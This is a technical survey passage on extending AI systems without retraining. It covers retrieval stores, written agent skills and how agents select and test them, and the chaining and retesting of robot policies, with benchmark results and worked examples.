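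### Looking text up instead of learning it

A searchable store lets a system use new text without any training on it. In the most common arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, the operator cuts documents into passages and computes a vector for each. When a question arrives, the system computes a vector for the question, finds the passages with the most similar vectors, and puts perhaps five of them in the prompt. A new refund rule, for example, becomes available as soon as the operator indexes it.

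An older design, the nearest-neighbour language model, looks up individual words. For each position in the stored text, it saves the model's internal vector for the preceding words along with the word that came next. While writing, the system finds the saved vectors closest to its current one and sees which words followed them. It then mixes the two predictions:

p(word) = λ p_store(word) + (1 − λ) p_model(word).

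Suppose the text so far is "Customers may request a refund within". The model gives "14" a probability of 0.4 and "30" a probability of 0.2. The store contains the company's own rules, and the weighted share among the nearest neighbours is 0.9 for "30" and 0.1 for "14". With λ = 0.5, "30" gets 0.55 and "14" gets 0.25, so the company's figure becomes the more likely of the two although the model's weights haven't changed.

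*SILO Language Models* (2023) used this design to deal with copyright, training the weights only on text with permissive licences and keeping riskier text in the store, where predictions could be traced to their source and material deleted on request. The model alone predicted unfamiliar kinds of text poorly. Adding the store closed much of the gap with Pythia, a model trained without such limits, and sometimes produced better results than Pythia's. Larger stores helped more. These results measure how well the model predicts the next word, not whether it answers questions correctly.

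A store suits the telephone company better than a FlexOlmo expert, because a store works with even a single page of text. But whoever runs the store must be able to read the documents, and the model may quote them word for word. A hospital that can't share its records could therefore contribute an expert but not a store, unless it ran the store itself.

### What happens as the store grows

A search returns a fixed number of passages, so new documents can displace old ones, much as new experts can. For example, the passage that answers a billing question might rank third in a search that returns five. If the company then adds four refund passages that match the question more closely, the billing passage drops to seventh and is left out of the model's prompt.

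*M-RAG* (2026) measured this effect on questions about long stories. The researchers kept the right document in the store while increasing the number of other documents from none to the full collection. With ordinary fixed-size passages, the answer score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell 45%, from 0.131 to 0.072. With the paper's own method, which searches short descriptions of meaning, it fell 11%, from 0.151 to 0.134. All of these scores are low, so the relative losses are more informative than the levels.

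The losses also depend on the kind of question. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) reports that ordinary retrieval's accuracy on complex reasoning questions fell from 58.6% to 43.2% as a collection of novels grew from about 56,000 tokens to its largest size. The accuracy of a method that first links the people and things in the text into a graph stayed roughly steady. But on the smallest collection, the graph method scored only 53.4%, so a company with one short handbook might do better without it.

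No search method is best for every collection size. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) found that the ranking of methods changed as the collection grew, even with the same questions. BM25, a decades-old method that matches words instead of vectors, performed best on large collections, and the gap reached nearly 20 points at 601 million tokens. *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* (2025) also found that vector search loses more accuracy as a collection grows than generative retrieval, in which a model produces the identifier of the right document. But a generative retriever usually has to learn its documents through training, which gives up the main advantage of a searchable store.

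### Irrelevant and conflicting passages

Irrelevant passages lower answer quality gradually. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the average answer score fell from 0.548 to 0.442, with no sudden collapse, as the share of retrieved passages replaced with random ones rose from 10% to 30%. An operator who waits for obvious failures could therefore miss the decline.

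False passages can do far more harm, because they may give the model a wrong answer instead of no answer. *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on multiple-choice questions with a deliberately corrupted store. It used 700 questions for each combination of four kinds of corruption and three levels of severity. The main effects ranged from 10 to 71 percentage points. The prompt didn't warn the models that passages might be wrong, so a warning might reduce the damage.

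A telephone company could accidentally create such a conflict if it shortens the time limit for refunds and adds the new rule without deleting the old one. A search may then return either rule or both. The company has to replace the old rule, or label each version with its dates so that the search can exclude expired ones.

### Retesting and deletion

Old tests are easier to repeat with a store than with a mixture of experts. The company can save the passages that each test question retrieved and, after adding documents, rerun only the searches. If a question still retrieves the same passages in the same order, the model receives the same prompt, so the old result still holds apart from any randomness in how the model writes. The company needs new answers only for the other questions.

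A mixture can be checked the same way, but this rarely saves much work. If the router computes shares from the selected experts alone, an old answer stays the same as long as the router never selects the new expert. But a 500-token question requires 16,000 separate selections across FlexOlmo's 32 layers, and a single change can alter everything after it. In practice, the company would have to repeat all its tests.

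Deleting a document from a simple store restores the earlier behaviour exactly, because the weights never changed and the search can again return only the earlier passages. The operator must also delete anything derived from the document, such as summaries, graph links and saved answers, and recompute any word counts that the search uses. If the company has since fine-tuned a model on conversations that quoted the document, that model's weights may still contain some of the document's content after the original is deleted.

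## Giving an agent written skills

A searchable store gives a model facts, but handling a refund also requires a procedure for what to look up first, how to calculate the amount, and when to stop and ask someone. In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced Agent Skills, a format for writing such procedures for agents. Agents are models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a file system or a web browser. A skill is a folder that must contain a file named SKILL.md with instructions in plain language, and it may also contain scripts, templates and reference files.

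### From a folder to a finished letter

Suppose the telephone company's office staff use a general-purpose agent, and someone writes this skill for it:

```
name: partial-month-refund
description: Work out and draft a refund when a customer
  cancels partway through a billing month.

1. Look up the monthly charge and the cancellation date.
2. Run scripts/prorate.py on them. Don't do the sum yourself.
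3. Read reference/approval.md. If the amount needs approval,
   stop and ask a supervisor.
4. Fill in assets/letter.txt.
5. Check that the letter and the script give the same amount.
```

When the agent starts, it receives only the name and description of each installed skill. A clerk then types that Ms Ortiz cancelled on 12 June and needs a refund letter. The description of one skill matches this request, so the model opens that skill's SKILL.md and reads the five steps. It finds that she pays 45 dollars a month and runs the script, which returns 45 × 18/30 = 27 dollars for the 18 unused days. This is below the 50-dollar limit in the approval file, so the model fills in the letter and compares the two amounts. If the clerk had asked about a late bill, the model would have had no reason to open the skill's folder, and the five steps would have taken up no room in its context, the text it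 works from.

Only the script is a program, so the model may misread or skip the rest of the skill, including the step about approval. The company therefore still needs ordinary software to block large payments. A skill can also do harm when the model follows it faithfully. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) points out that a loaded skill affects how an agent plans, uses tools and decides to stop, and can mislead the agent when the skill's assumptions don't fit the task. For example, the script's answer is wrong if Ms Ortiz pays by the year.

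The methods in earlier sections extend a narrow model to new cases. A written skill instead takes a general model, which could have attempted a refund anyway, and restricts it to the company's way of doing one. The same question arises of whether a tested result holds under new conditions. If the company has shown that the agent handles refunds well with this skill, it still needs to know whether that remains true once the agent has twenty others.

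### How much curated skills help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured the effect of skills by running the same tasks with and without them. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and office work. Each task has its own sealed environment, a set of human-written skills for that class of problem, and a program that checks the result. The task instructions never name a skill, and reviewers rejected skills that gave away the answer. Li and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and files. Each configuration attempted every task three times with skills and three times without.

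The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 configurations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The table shows some of them, with gains calculated before rounding.

| Model and harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
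| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 41.1% | 48.2% | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

The two rows for Opus 4.7 show that the harness matters as well as the model. Without skills, the two harnesses scored about the same, but with the same skills, Claude Code scored eight points higher. A company therefore can't assume that a skill tested in one harness will work as well in another.

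The average probably overstates what a skill adds to an ordinary task, because the benchmark's reviewers dropped tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The gains are also concentrated, with the ten tasks that benefited most improving by 67.0 points on average and the other 77 by about 10. Natural science gained the most (28.8 points), and software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7) the least. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialised procedures that were rare in the models' training data. A company's own refund rules would be one example.

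Thirteen tasks had lower pass rates with skills. The largest drops, of 7.4 points, were on a task about scheduling exams and one about detecting data theft. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so 7.4 points is four runs, which could easily be chance. The run logs are better evidence of harm. In them, Li and colleagues found skills that prescribed a needlessly heavy method, replaced a better approach the model would have taken by itself, or sent the agent to a solver it couldn't debug. These skills described one correct method but lacked an interface, meaning a statement of when the method applied and what simpler method to fall back on.

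Agents did badly with skills they wrote themselves. In three configurations, the agent first wrote its own skills and then attempted the task with only those. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while curated skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points in the same configurations. Some of the agent's skills contained confident mistakes. The agent never opened others, and writing skills took effort away from the task, so the lower pass rates don't reflect only the quality of the text.

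Large amounts of guidance helped less than moderate amounts. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and those with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Tasks that need four or more skills may be harder, but skill length showed a similar pattern. Compact and standard-length skills brought gains of 19.0 and 21.5 points, detailed ones 14.5, and comprehensive documentation 0.7.

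### Choosing from a large library

Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 skills in public collections, up from about 37,000 in January 2026. Some appear in more than one collection, so the number of distinct skills is lower. The median SKILL.md is about 1,200 tokens, so a thousand of that length would total about 1.2 million. An agent with a large library has to choose skills from their short descriptions and may pick the wrong one.

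SkillsBench mostly avoids this problem because each task comes with its own few skills, and the agents usually opened them. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) studied larger libraries and found that agents often failed to load the skills they needed. In one run, GLM-5's plan listed three skills to load, but it opened only the first. The paper recommends that once a library reaches about a hundred skills, a separate step should choose a shortlist before the agent starts work. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes measuring how much poor choices hurt performance by running each task once with skills that a person picked and once with the whole library installed, then comparing the scores.

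A shortlist has to contain the skills the task needs and no others, and sometimes their order matters too. *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillComposer, a small model that chooses the skills, their number and their order together. In the paper's example, a user wants to know which river stations in Michigan flooded during one week. From a library of 196 skills, SkillComposer picks one that fetches the official flood levels, one that downloads the water levels and one that compares them. The first two could run in either order, but the third needs the results of both.

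SkillComposer builds the list one skill at a time until it predicts a stop. At step t, it gives skill i the score

ℓₜ(i) + rᵢ + 0.5σᵢ.

Here ℓₜ(i) depends on the request and the skills already chosen, rᵢ measures how well the words of the request match the skill's description, and σᵢ estimates whether the skill belongs anywhere in the list. The agent's weights stay fixed, but Zhao and colleagues had to train the selector on 9,872 examples. Language models wrote all but 65 of them. The selector also chooses from a fixed set of skills, so adding one probably means training the selector again.

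On 65 real tasks kept out of training, SkillComposer chose exactly the right set of skills 20.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for taking the two best matches by wording. A partly right list can still be useful, so Zhao and colleagues also ran two agents with the chosen skills on 75 SkillsBench tasks.

| Skills supplied | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| All 196 | 29.3% | 38.7% |
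| Top three from a search | 44.0% | 41.8% |
| SkillComposer's choice | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| The correct skills for each task | 51.1% | 48.4% |

Supplying every skill lost much of the possible gain, particularly for GPT-5.2-Codex. An ordinary search recovered most of it. SkillComposer had three more successes than the search in 225 runs with one agent and five more with the other, so the experiment doesn't establish that its more elaborate method produces better work, though it did use shorter prompts. Zhao and colleagues also didn't test the same skills in different orders, which would have shown how much the order contributes.

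### When loaded instructions interfere

Even when an agent chooses the right skills, several documents can end up in one context. Attention lets the text of one skill affect how the model handles the next, and a heading between them doesn't stop this. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, tested whether changing one set of instructions can alter behaviour that another set governs. They used an agent that scores job advertisements from 1 to 5 on how well they match a candidate's CV. They ran it on 12 advertisements, three times each, with four versions of its instructions.

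Adding one irrelevant job category to a shared rules file raised the average score from 2.72 to 2.89. The 95% confidence interval for the rise (0.03 to 0.31) only just excludes zero, and none of the agent's recommendations changed. The edited table and the score were also less separate than the paper's argument requires. Lin and Liu chose this score because it depends on that table more directly than the agent's other scores do. Adding a 200-line module about judging recipes, the change most like installing an unrelated skill, had no detectable effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence that edits to shared rules can affect other parts of the agent than that any extra skill will disturb them.

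Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, found much larger effects with short rules about the form of an answer, such as "use at most 50 words" or "reply in valid JSON" (a data format). They gave three models random combinations of up to twenty rules and measured the average share of the rules that each reply followed. With one rule, the share was about 96% for all three models. With five, it was 82% to 85%. With twenty, it was 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

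Part of this fall was unavoidable because some rules contradict each other. No answer can have both at most 50 words and at least 150. Of the 231 pairs of rules, 15 are impossible in this way, and a random set of 20 of the 22 rules contains about 12 of those pairs on average. The more worrying conflicts are between rules that a model could follow together but doesn't. For example, replies never combined exactly five bullet points with a section on assumptions. Anand and Chattaraj estimate that about 12% of the remaining pairs conflict in this way, although the upper bound of their confidence interval is 11.6%.

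In another test, a model rewrote each set of rules once, grouping the rules and stating which should take priority in a conflict. Across sets of eight to twenty rules, this raised obedience by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini, with no clear effect for Sonnet. A company could do the same for skills that its agents often load together, but it would need to test the rewritten set as a new text.

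Skills, unlike these lists, are mostly procedure, but several skills may each contain rules about format, tone or length, and those rules can conflict. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open-weight models and found that the first of two conflicting lines won 72% to 95% of the time when both were in a single message, but only 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. So the same two skills could produce different letters depending on whether the harness loads them in one message or two. Extra instructions can also make a model worse at the task, as *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports for mathematics, programming and questions that need several facts.

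### Admitting a skill only after a test

One way to address these problems is to run regression tests on every change to a skill library and reject any change that fails. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) automates this. After each batch of tasks, a model uses the failures to propose up to four edits, each adding, changing or removing one skill. The system then tests each edit on up to 36 earlier tasks, half that the agent had failed and half that it had passed.

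First it reruns these tasks with the current library. Let F₀ be the number of old failures that now succeed, and R₀ the number of old successes that now fail. With the edit in place, the same counts are F and R. GRASP accepts an edit only if

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀.

Suppose F₀ is 3 and R₀ is 1. An edit with F = 8 and R = 2 has a net gain of 4, but GRASP rejects it because it causes one more failure among the old successes. GRASP accepts an edit with F = 5 and R = 1, even though its net gain is only 2.

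Moll and colleagues tried GRASP on MedAgentBench, where an agent looks up and updates simulated patient records. The table shows how the open model gpt-oss-120b did under different rules for accepting edits.

| Rule for changing the library | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No skills | 40.6% |
| Apply every edit, one proposal per batch | 40.1% |
| Apply every edit, up to four proposals per batch | 63.5% |
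| Run the tests but choose an edit at random | 67.2% |
| Require a net gain, with no limit on new failures | 81.8% |
| Full GRASP rule | 88.8% |

Requiring a net gain accounts for most of the improvement over unchecked editing. The limit on new failures adds 7.0 points, not much more than the 5.8-point spread between repeated runs. The tests take up 411 of the 534 model calls in each batch, but they keep the library to about five skills. On the same benchmark, the other four models that Moll and colleagues tested gained between 17.2 and 40.3 points. GRASP helped much less where tasks vary more, adding 0.9 points on open-ended work with an operating system.

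The second condition limits the number of failures but doesn't protect any particular task, so an edit that restores one old success and breaks another leaves R unchanged and can pass. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), a system for answering questions about company filings, is stricter. Every protected case that the current library gets right must stay right, and the new skill must not activate on test questions outside its scope.

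*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attaches a contract to each skill, stating when the skill applies and what an observer should see if the agent follows the skill properly. The contract may be too loose if a run satisfies it but the task fails, or too strict if a run breaks it but the task succeeds. *Skill-V* then proposes a revision and accepts it only if the new contract predicts the outcomes of stored runs at least as well as the old one.

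On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the full system succeeded 95.3% of the time, against 75.0% without this check. Ma and colleagues also trained the agent itself throughout, so this isn't extension without retraining. To separate the two effects, they froze the trained agent at the end and tested it with no skills (78.6%), with the original library (89.0%) and with the revised one (95.3%).

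The check compares a contract with old runs and doesn't run the agent again, so a skill's revised procedure can pass before any agent has followed it. The check also applies only to revisions, and Skill-V makes new skills available immediately, without a test. When Ma and colleagues let the library gain skills but never revise them, success was 68.8%, compared with 73.4% for a library that never changed.

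### What the tests can miss

GRASP's test includes at most 18 tasks the agent previously passed. If an edit breaks one in twenty such tasks, a random sample of 18 will miss all the broken ones about 40% of the time. A larger sample would catch more of this damage, but the company would have to run it for every proposed edit.

Skills can also fit the test tasks too closely. *VISE* (2026) tested skills produced by several automatic methods on the original tasks and on variants with different data, formats or requirements. Agents without skills scored about 41 out of 100 on both. Agents with skills from one method, CoEvoSkills, scored 49.4 on the original tasks but 36.6 on the variants, which was worse than having no skills. Skills from some other methods kept their advantage on the variants, but a developer who tests only on the original tasks can't tell which skills will do so.

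A skill may also depend on the software around it. When Moll and colleagues moved a skill library that had passed GRASP's tests to another medical benchmark, where the agent calls its tools differently, average accuracy was 47.2% with the skills and 51.5% without them. The results varied widely between runs, but a drop makes sense because the agent had learned from the skills to write tool calls that the new system couldn't parse.

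The tests cover only one library, so they don't cover skills a user later installs from elsewhere. Lin and Liu calculate that one public collection of more than 10,000 skills contains over 50 million pairs, and they suggest testing random pairs and the pairs that seem most likely to conflict.

Changing the model can also invalidate a result. GPT-5.4 scored 72.4% on MedAgentBench with skills that GRASP had developed using gpt-oss-120b, and 85.4% with skills developed using GPT-5.4 itself. Lin and Liu therefore call for a full retest at every model upgrade. Moll and colleagues note that a provider can change a model without notice, so a company that rents its model may not know when to retest.

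## Chaining robot skills

The last option on the telephone company's list was to chain separately built policies, and robotics research provides direct evidence about such chains. A robot's policy takes in camera images or position readings and outputs the next small movement. Roboticists use "skill" to mean a policy for one short job, such as opening a drawer. These skills are trained networks, unlike an agent's written skills. To do a new task, a controller runs several skills in sequence and switches whenever the current one reaches its goal.

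Each skill works only from certain starting states. A state consists of the arm's position, its grip and the position of every nearby object. A skill's success region is the set of starting states from which it succeeds at least as often as its developer requires. For a skill that lifts a cube, the region might include every state in which the fingers already hold the cube, and none in which the cube is out of reach. When skills are chained, one skill can meet its own goal but finish in a state outside the next skill's region. For example, a drawer-opening skill succeeds once the drawer is open, even if the open drawer blocks the arm's next movement.

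Suppose skill A succeeds 95% of the time, and 80% of its successes end in the region of states where skill B works. B succeeds 98% of the time when it starts in that region and always fails otherwise. The chain then succeeds 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.98 = 74% of the time, although multiplying the success rates from separate tests of A and B would give 93%. The factor of 0.80 depends on both skills, so it cannot be measured by testing either one alone.

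### Skills trained for their own handoffs

A developer who knows the order of the skills in advance can train each one to start from the states in which the previous one ends. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, did this with a simulated robot arm that reaches for a cube, grasps it and lifts it 10 centimetres. They trained the reaching skill first, ran it 500 times and saved the full state of the simulator at each success. They then trained the grasping skill from starting states drawn at random from those saved, and prepared the lifting skill in the same way. They repeated the whole process with 15 random seeds and ran each finished chain 30 times.

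Reaching succeeded in 95.6% of the 450 chained runs, grasping in 91.2% of the runs where reaching succeeded, and lifting in 98.5% of the runs where grasping succeeded. These rates multiply to 85.8%, the success rate of the whole chain. Rates measured inside a chain always multiply to the chain's own rate, so a prediction has to use the rates from testing each skill separately. Those were 97.8%, 94.0% and 98.7%, which multiply to about 90.7%, so the chain did about five points worse than predicted. The two handoffs account for at most about three of those points, since reaching comes before both of them and still did 2.2 points worse in the chain than in its own test.

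Nouri and colleagues also trained a single policy on the whole task. It succeeded more often on average than the chain (91.4%), but one of its 15 training runs produced a policy that never succeeded, while the worst chain succeeded 66.7% of the time. The other 14 runs averaged about 98%, so a developer who tests policies before using them would discard the failure and keep a better policy than the typical chain. The chain needed less training, about 195,000 steps compared with 292,000, but it also had different rewards and a scripted routine for closing the gripper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the task.

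Splitting a task into skills is more useful when the task changes. To teach a robot to stack one cube on another, Nouri and colleagues froze the three existing skills and trained only a fourth, for placing. The old skills lifted the cube in 385 of 450 runs, and the new one completed the stack in 322 of those, or 71.6% of all runs.

Another experiment reused skills without new training in a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. One skill walked to a given spot and another crossed a doorway. With a handwritten plan for each of ten unfamiliar layouts, the two skills reached the goal 55.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a single policy. This was lower than the skills' individual success rates would suggest. Each skill was trained until it succeeded 95% of the time, and at that rate even the longest route, which needs five skill calls, would succeed 77% of the time. One possible cause is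 that the walking skill was trained in only one room.

### New routes and new instructions

Training for known handoffs doesn't help when the order of skills changes. *RoboCoach* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested new orders on two real robots. Each robot had one frozen base model and a separate adapter for each kind of skill, such as picking, placing or pressing. A router named the next subtask, the matching adapter carried it out, and a judge model used camera images to determine when the subtask was complete.

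Before the test, the researchers improved the adapters with 150 extra demonstrations per robot. They chose which subtasks to demonstrate by running the skills inside a learned model that predicts video of what the robot would do, and noting where each run first got stuck. They then tried four routes that were absent from all training, 20 times each. The table compares the results with those on the familiar tasks that supplied the skills.

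| New route | Successes | Successes on the familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table, then make tea | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 (table), 18 of 20 (tea) |
| Press the green button, then pull the lamp cord | 3 of 20 | 14 of 20 (two buttons), 17 of 20 (lamp) |
| Place two shoes in reverse order, then close the box | 5 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Press two buttons in reverse order | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The average success rate over the new routes was 35%. The baseline, a single shared adapter trained on the same number of extra demonstrations spread evenly over the tasks, failed all 80 trials. But it also did poorly on most of the familiar tasks, succeeding in 4 of 20 trials on the buttons and 5 of 20 on the shoes, so its failure on the new routes doesn't show that separate adapters made recombination possible.

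Seven successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 59%. The two reversed routes are still informative because the robots, objects and skills were the same in both orders. Together, they fell from 26 successes in 40 trials to 12 in 40, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The drop was even larger on the button and lamp route. The familiar tasks include these two skills along with others, so one skill must have succeeded at least 70% of the time there and the other at least 85%. Multiplying those rates gives about 60%, but the new route succeeded only 15% of the time.

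Part of the loss may come from switching too early. When Liu and colleagues tested the judge on recorded video, it treated 18 of 110 unfinished subtasks as complete. After such a mistake, the next skill starts from a state that a successful run of the previous skill would never produce.

A user can also give a policy the whole sequence as one instruction. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated pilot in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, where the instruction was to place a bookmark and then a pen on the same open book. Two fine-tuned policies, π0.5 and OpenWAM-α, each failed all ten attempts. A general agent built on GPT-6 Astra, with no robot-specific training and no demonstration of the task, succeeded in all ten. Partial scores imply that π0.5 placed the bookmark first in eight attempts and OpenWAM-α in seven, after which they stopped. In other attempts, the policies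 went straight to the pen.

This was a small pilot with a single instruction. The policies had learned to put a pen in a holder or on a ruler, but never on a book, so both the sequence and one of its two subtasks were new to them. Because they received both steps at once, the pilot tested whether they could follow a two-part instruction, not whether one skill could start where another ended. A controller that gave them one step at a time might have got further.

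The agent did worse than OpenWAM-α across the benchmark's 26 standard tasks, succeeding 46.7% of the time compared with 55.3%. On tasks that demand high precision, it succeeded only 11.3% of the time. Yao and colleagues therefore let the agent call a fine-tuned policy as a tool. The agent succeeded 56.0% of the time when it could call a policy that succeeded 49.2% of the time alone.

Passing control between the agent and the policy caused new failures. Together they failed 49 episodes that the agent had completed alone, and in 30 of these they lost or misplaced an object while the policy was running or just after the agent took over again. On one task, the policy succeeded 60% of the time alone but only 5% with the agent. The policy needed most of the available steps even when everything went well, which left little time to recover a dropped object. Yao and colleagues also found that the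 policy kept following the original instruction because the agent had no way to give it a smaller goal.

### What blocks the next skill

These experiments show how much performance a chain can lose, but not which feature of the handoff causes the loss. In *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) separated three possible causes in a simulated kitchen: the arm is in an unusual position, the scene looks unfamiliar to the camera, or something is physically in the way. They used a frozen π0.5, which performs different skills depending on its instruction. They saved ten handoffs from each of 64 ordered pairs of skills, then replayed all 640 under different conditions.

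The skills succeeded 98.0% of the time when run alone, but only 14.2% of the time when started directly after another skill. Returning the arm to its home position between skills, a standard remedy, raised this to 82.8%. Most of the drop therefore came from where the first skill had left the arm.

For the remaining failures, Zhang and colleagues first hid the moved objects from the camera but left them physically in place. Success rose by only 1.7 points, which could be chance. Returning the objects to their original positions then raised success to 92.8% and reduced collisions from 17.8% of handoffs to 2.0%. In the clearest example, the robot opens the middle drawer and then has to push a plate. With the arm returned home, it hit the drawer in all ten trials, and in all ten again when the drawer was hidden from the camera. With the drawer closed, it succeeded every time.

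The same open drawer barely affected three other skills, including turning on the stove. A skill's success region therefore depends on the path its policy takes. A general description of the scene, such as "the drawer is open", doesn't reveal whether the skill will work, even when a person would expect it to.

### Measuring the space a skill needs

The policy hit the drawer because it repeated its usual movement regardless of the obstacle. This rigidity also makes the movement predictable. Zhang and colleagues ran each skill alone from its normal starting states, kept the successful runs (37 to 89 per skill) and divided the space around the robot into cells one centimetre wide. For each cell x, they calculated

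E(x) = (successful runs in which the robot passed through x) / (all successful runs).

A skill's envelope is a map that gives, for each cell, the fraction E of successful runs in which the robot's arm, its gripper or anything it carried passed through that cell. Before a skill starts, a program warns of a collision if an object moved by an earlier skill occupies a cell where E is at least 0.05. For example, if the arm passed through a cell in 3 of 50 successful runs, E is 0.06 there, and a drawer occupying that cell triggers the warning. A second program looks for places outside the envelopes of all the remaining skills, where the robot could put an object without blocking a later step.

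The developer measures one envelope per skill rather than one per pair of skills. In the 640 handoffs, a random collision had more overlap between objects and envelopes than a random safe handoff 94.6% of the time, or 94.4% when a single depth camera replaced the simulator's exact positions. Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula that converts the overlap into a chance of success. On the same kind of ranking measure, the formula scored 90.2% at predicting whether the next skill would succeed, while the best of three general vision-language models scored 79%. That model marked nearly every skill as blocked by the open drawer, including turning on the stove.

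π0.5 could open drawers reliably, but when asked to close the drawer to clear an obstruction, it succeeded only once in 280 attempts. A short handwritten program succeeded in 138 of 140. When the program ran after each envelope warning, the second skill succeeded in 92.3% of all 640 handoffs, almost the same as when the simulator put everything back (92.8%). Running the program only after the arm hit something gave 91.4%, so most of the gain came from having the program. Checking in advance still avoids the collision, which matters more on a real robot than in a simulator.

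### Choosing the order

A controller can sometimes avoid an obstruction by changing the order of the skills. For each permitted order, it estimates each skill's chance of success from the state it expects the earlier skills to leave, then multiplies these estimates together. It picks the order with the largest product. Suppose opening the drawer and pushing the plate each succeed 98% of the time in a clear kitchen, but pushing the plate always fails once the drawer is open. Starting with the drawer gives 0.98 × 0 = 0, while starting with the plate gives 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.96. The collision warning needs data only from successful runs, but estimating the chances of success also requires records of failed handoffs.

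Some goals fix part of the order of the skills, since a robot can't put a bowl in a drawer before opening it. In other cases, every order has a conflict. The controller may then close a drawer it was asked to open, run the blocked skill, and open the drawer again at the end.

Zhang and colleagues tested ordering and clearing together on 128 chains of three or four goals that involved a drawer. With a random order and the arm returned home before each skill, 29.7% of the chains reached every goal. Ordering and clearing raised this to 93.8%. The hardest cases were four sets of goals involving two drawers, in which no order avoids a conflict. Success on these rose from 0 of 32 to 28 of 32.

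Zhang and colleagues tested one policy in one simulated kitchen, and their only repairs were programs for moving two drawers. Someone would have to write or generate other programs for loose objects, which they plan to try later, along with real robots. A policy that steers around obstacles would also be harder to measure this way, because its path in a clear scene wouldn't show what it does in a cluttered one. Envelopes also don't predict a slipping grip, which was a common cause of failure when Yao and colleagues' agent and policy shared control.

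### Blending two policies for the same skill

Another way to improve a chain without changing any weights is to strengthen a weak skill. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compose Your Policies!*, combine two frozen policies that have both learned the same task, perhaps one from colour images and the other from three-dimensional points. Their method, General Policy Composition, applies to policies that start with a random sequence of movements and refine it over several steps. At each step, both policies propose a correction, s₁ and s₂, and the robot uses

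s = w s₁ + (1 − w) s₂,

where w is between 0 and 1. If one policy's correction is too large by 2 and the other's too small by 1, then w = 1/3 gives (1/3)(2) + (2/3)(−1) = 0, and the errors cancel. Cao and colleagues prove that some w always gives an average squared error no larger than the better policy's. The proof concerns the error in each correction, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot completes the task more often. It also doesn't say which w to use. They find one by trying values in steps of 0.1, with up to 200 simulated runs for each.

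On a task of placing an empty cup, the two policies succeeded 42% and 62% of the time, and the best blend succeeded 86% of the time. That was the best result from nine settings, so it is probably a little too high by chance. Average gains over the better policy were smaller, at most 7.55 points across four standard simulated tasks. On real robots, the blend placed bottles in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 7 and 11 for the two policies it combined, but 20 trials are too few to establish a difference.

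Blending a working policy with one that can't do the task lowers the success rate. On a hammering task, one parent policy succeeded 76% of the time and the other never did, and no blend in the search succeeded more than 61% of the time. The search can avoid this by giving the failing policy a weight of zero.

General Policy Composition blends policies; it doesn't chain skills or fix the handoffs between them. A blend moves differently from both of the policies it combines, so the states it can reliably start from and the states it finishes in may also differ. A developer who puts a blend into a chain has in effect replaced a skill, and earlier tests of the handoffs into and out of that skill may no longer apply.

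### Choosing what to retest after replacing a skill

Ten skills can form 5,040 four-step sequences in which no skill repeats. Replacing one skill could change the 2,016 sequences that include it. Testing only the skills that run immediately before and after it isn't enough, because a drawer left open in the first step may not block anything until the fourth.

In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied how much of this testing a developer can skip. In their main task, two simulated arms fit a peg into a hole in four phases: reach, grasp, lift and place. They trained four versions of the skill for each phase, differing only in the random seed. Each update replaces one skill in one of the four chains with one of the three other versions of that skill, which gives 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 possible updates. They ran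 the chain before and after each update from the same 100 starting positions.

They also tested each of the 16 skills alone by having it control the arms for the whole task, not only for its own phase. One reaching skill succeeded 88% of the time, and none of the others exceeded 32%. Putting the strong reaching skill into the other three chains raised their success from 16%, 19% and 31% to 68%, 74% and 77%. Replacing it in its own chain lowered success from 71% to between 12% and 40%. On average, replacing a reaching skill had no detectable effect, because the large gains and losses cancelled out. A developer who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that such updates were harmless.

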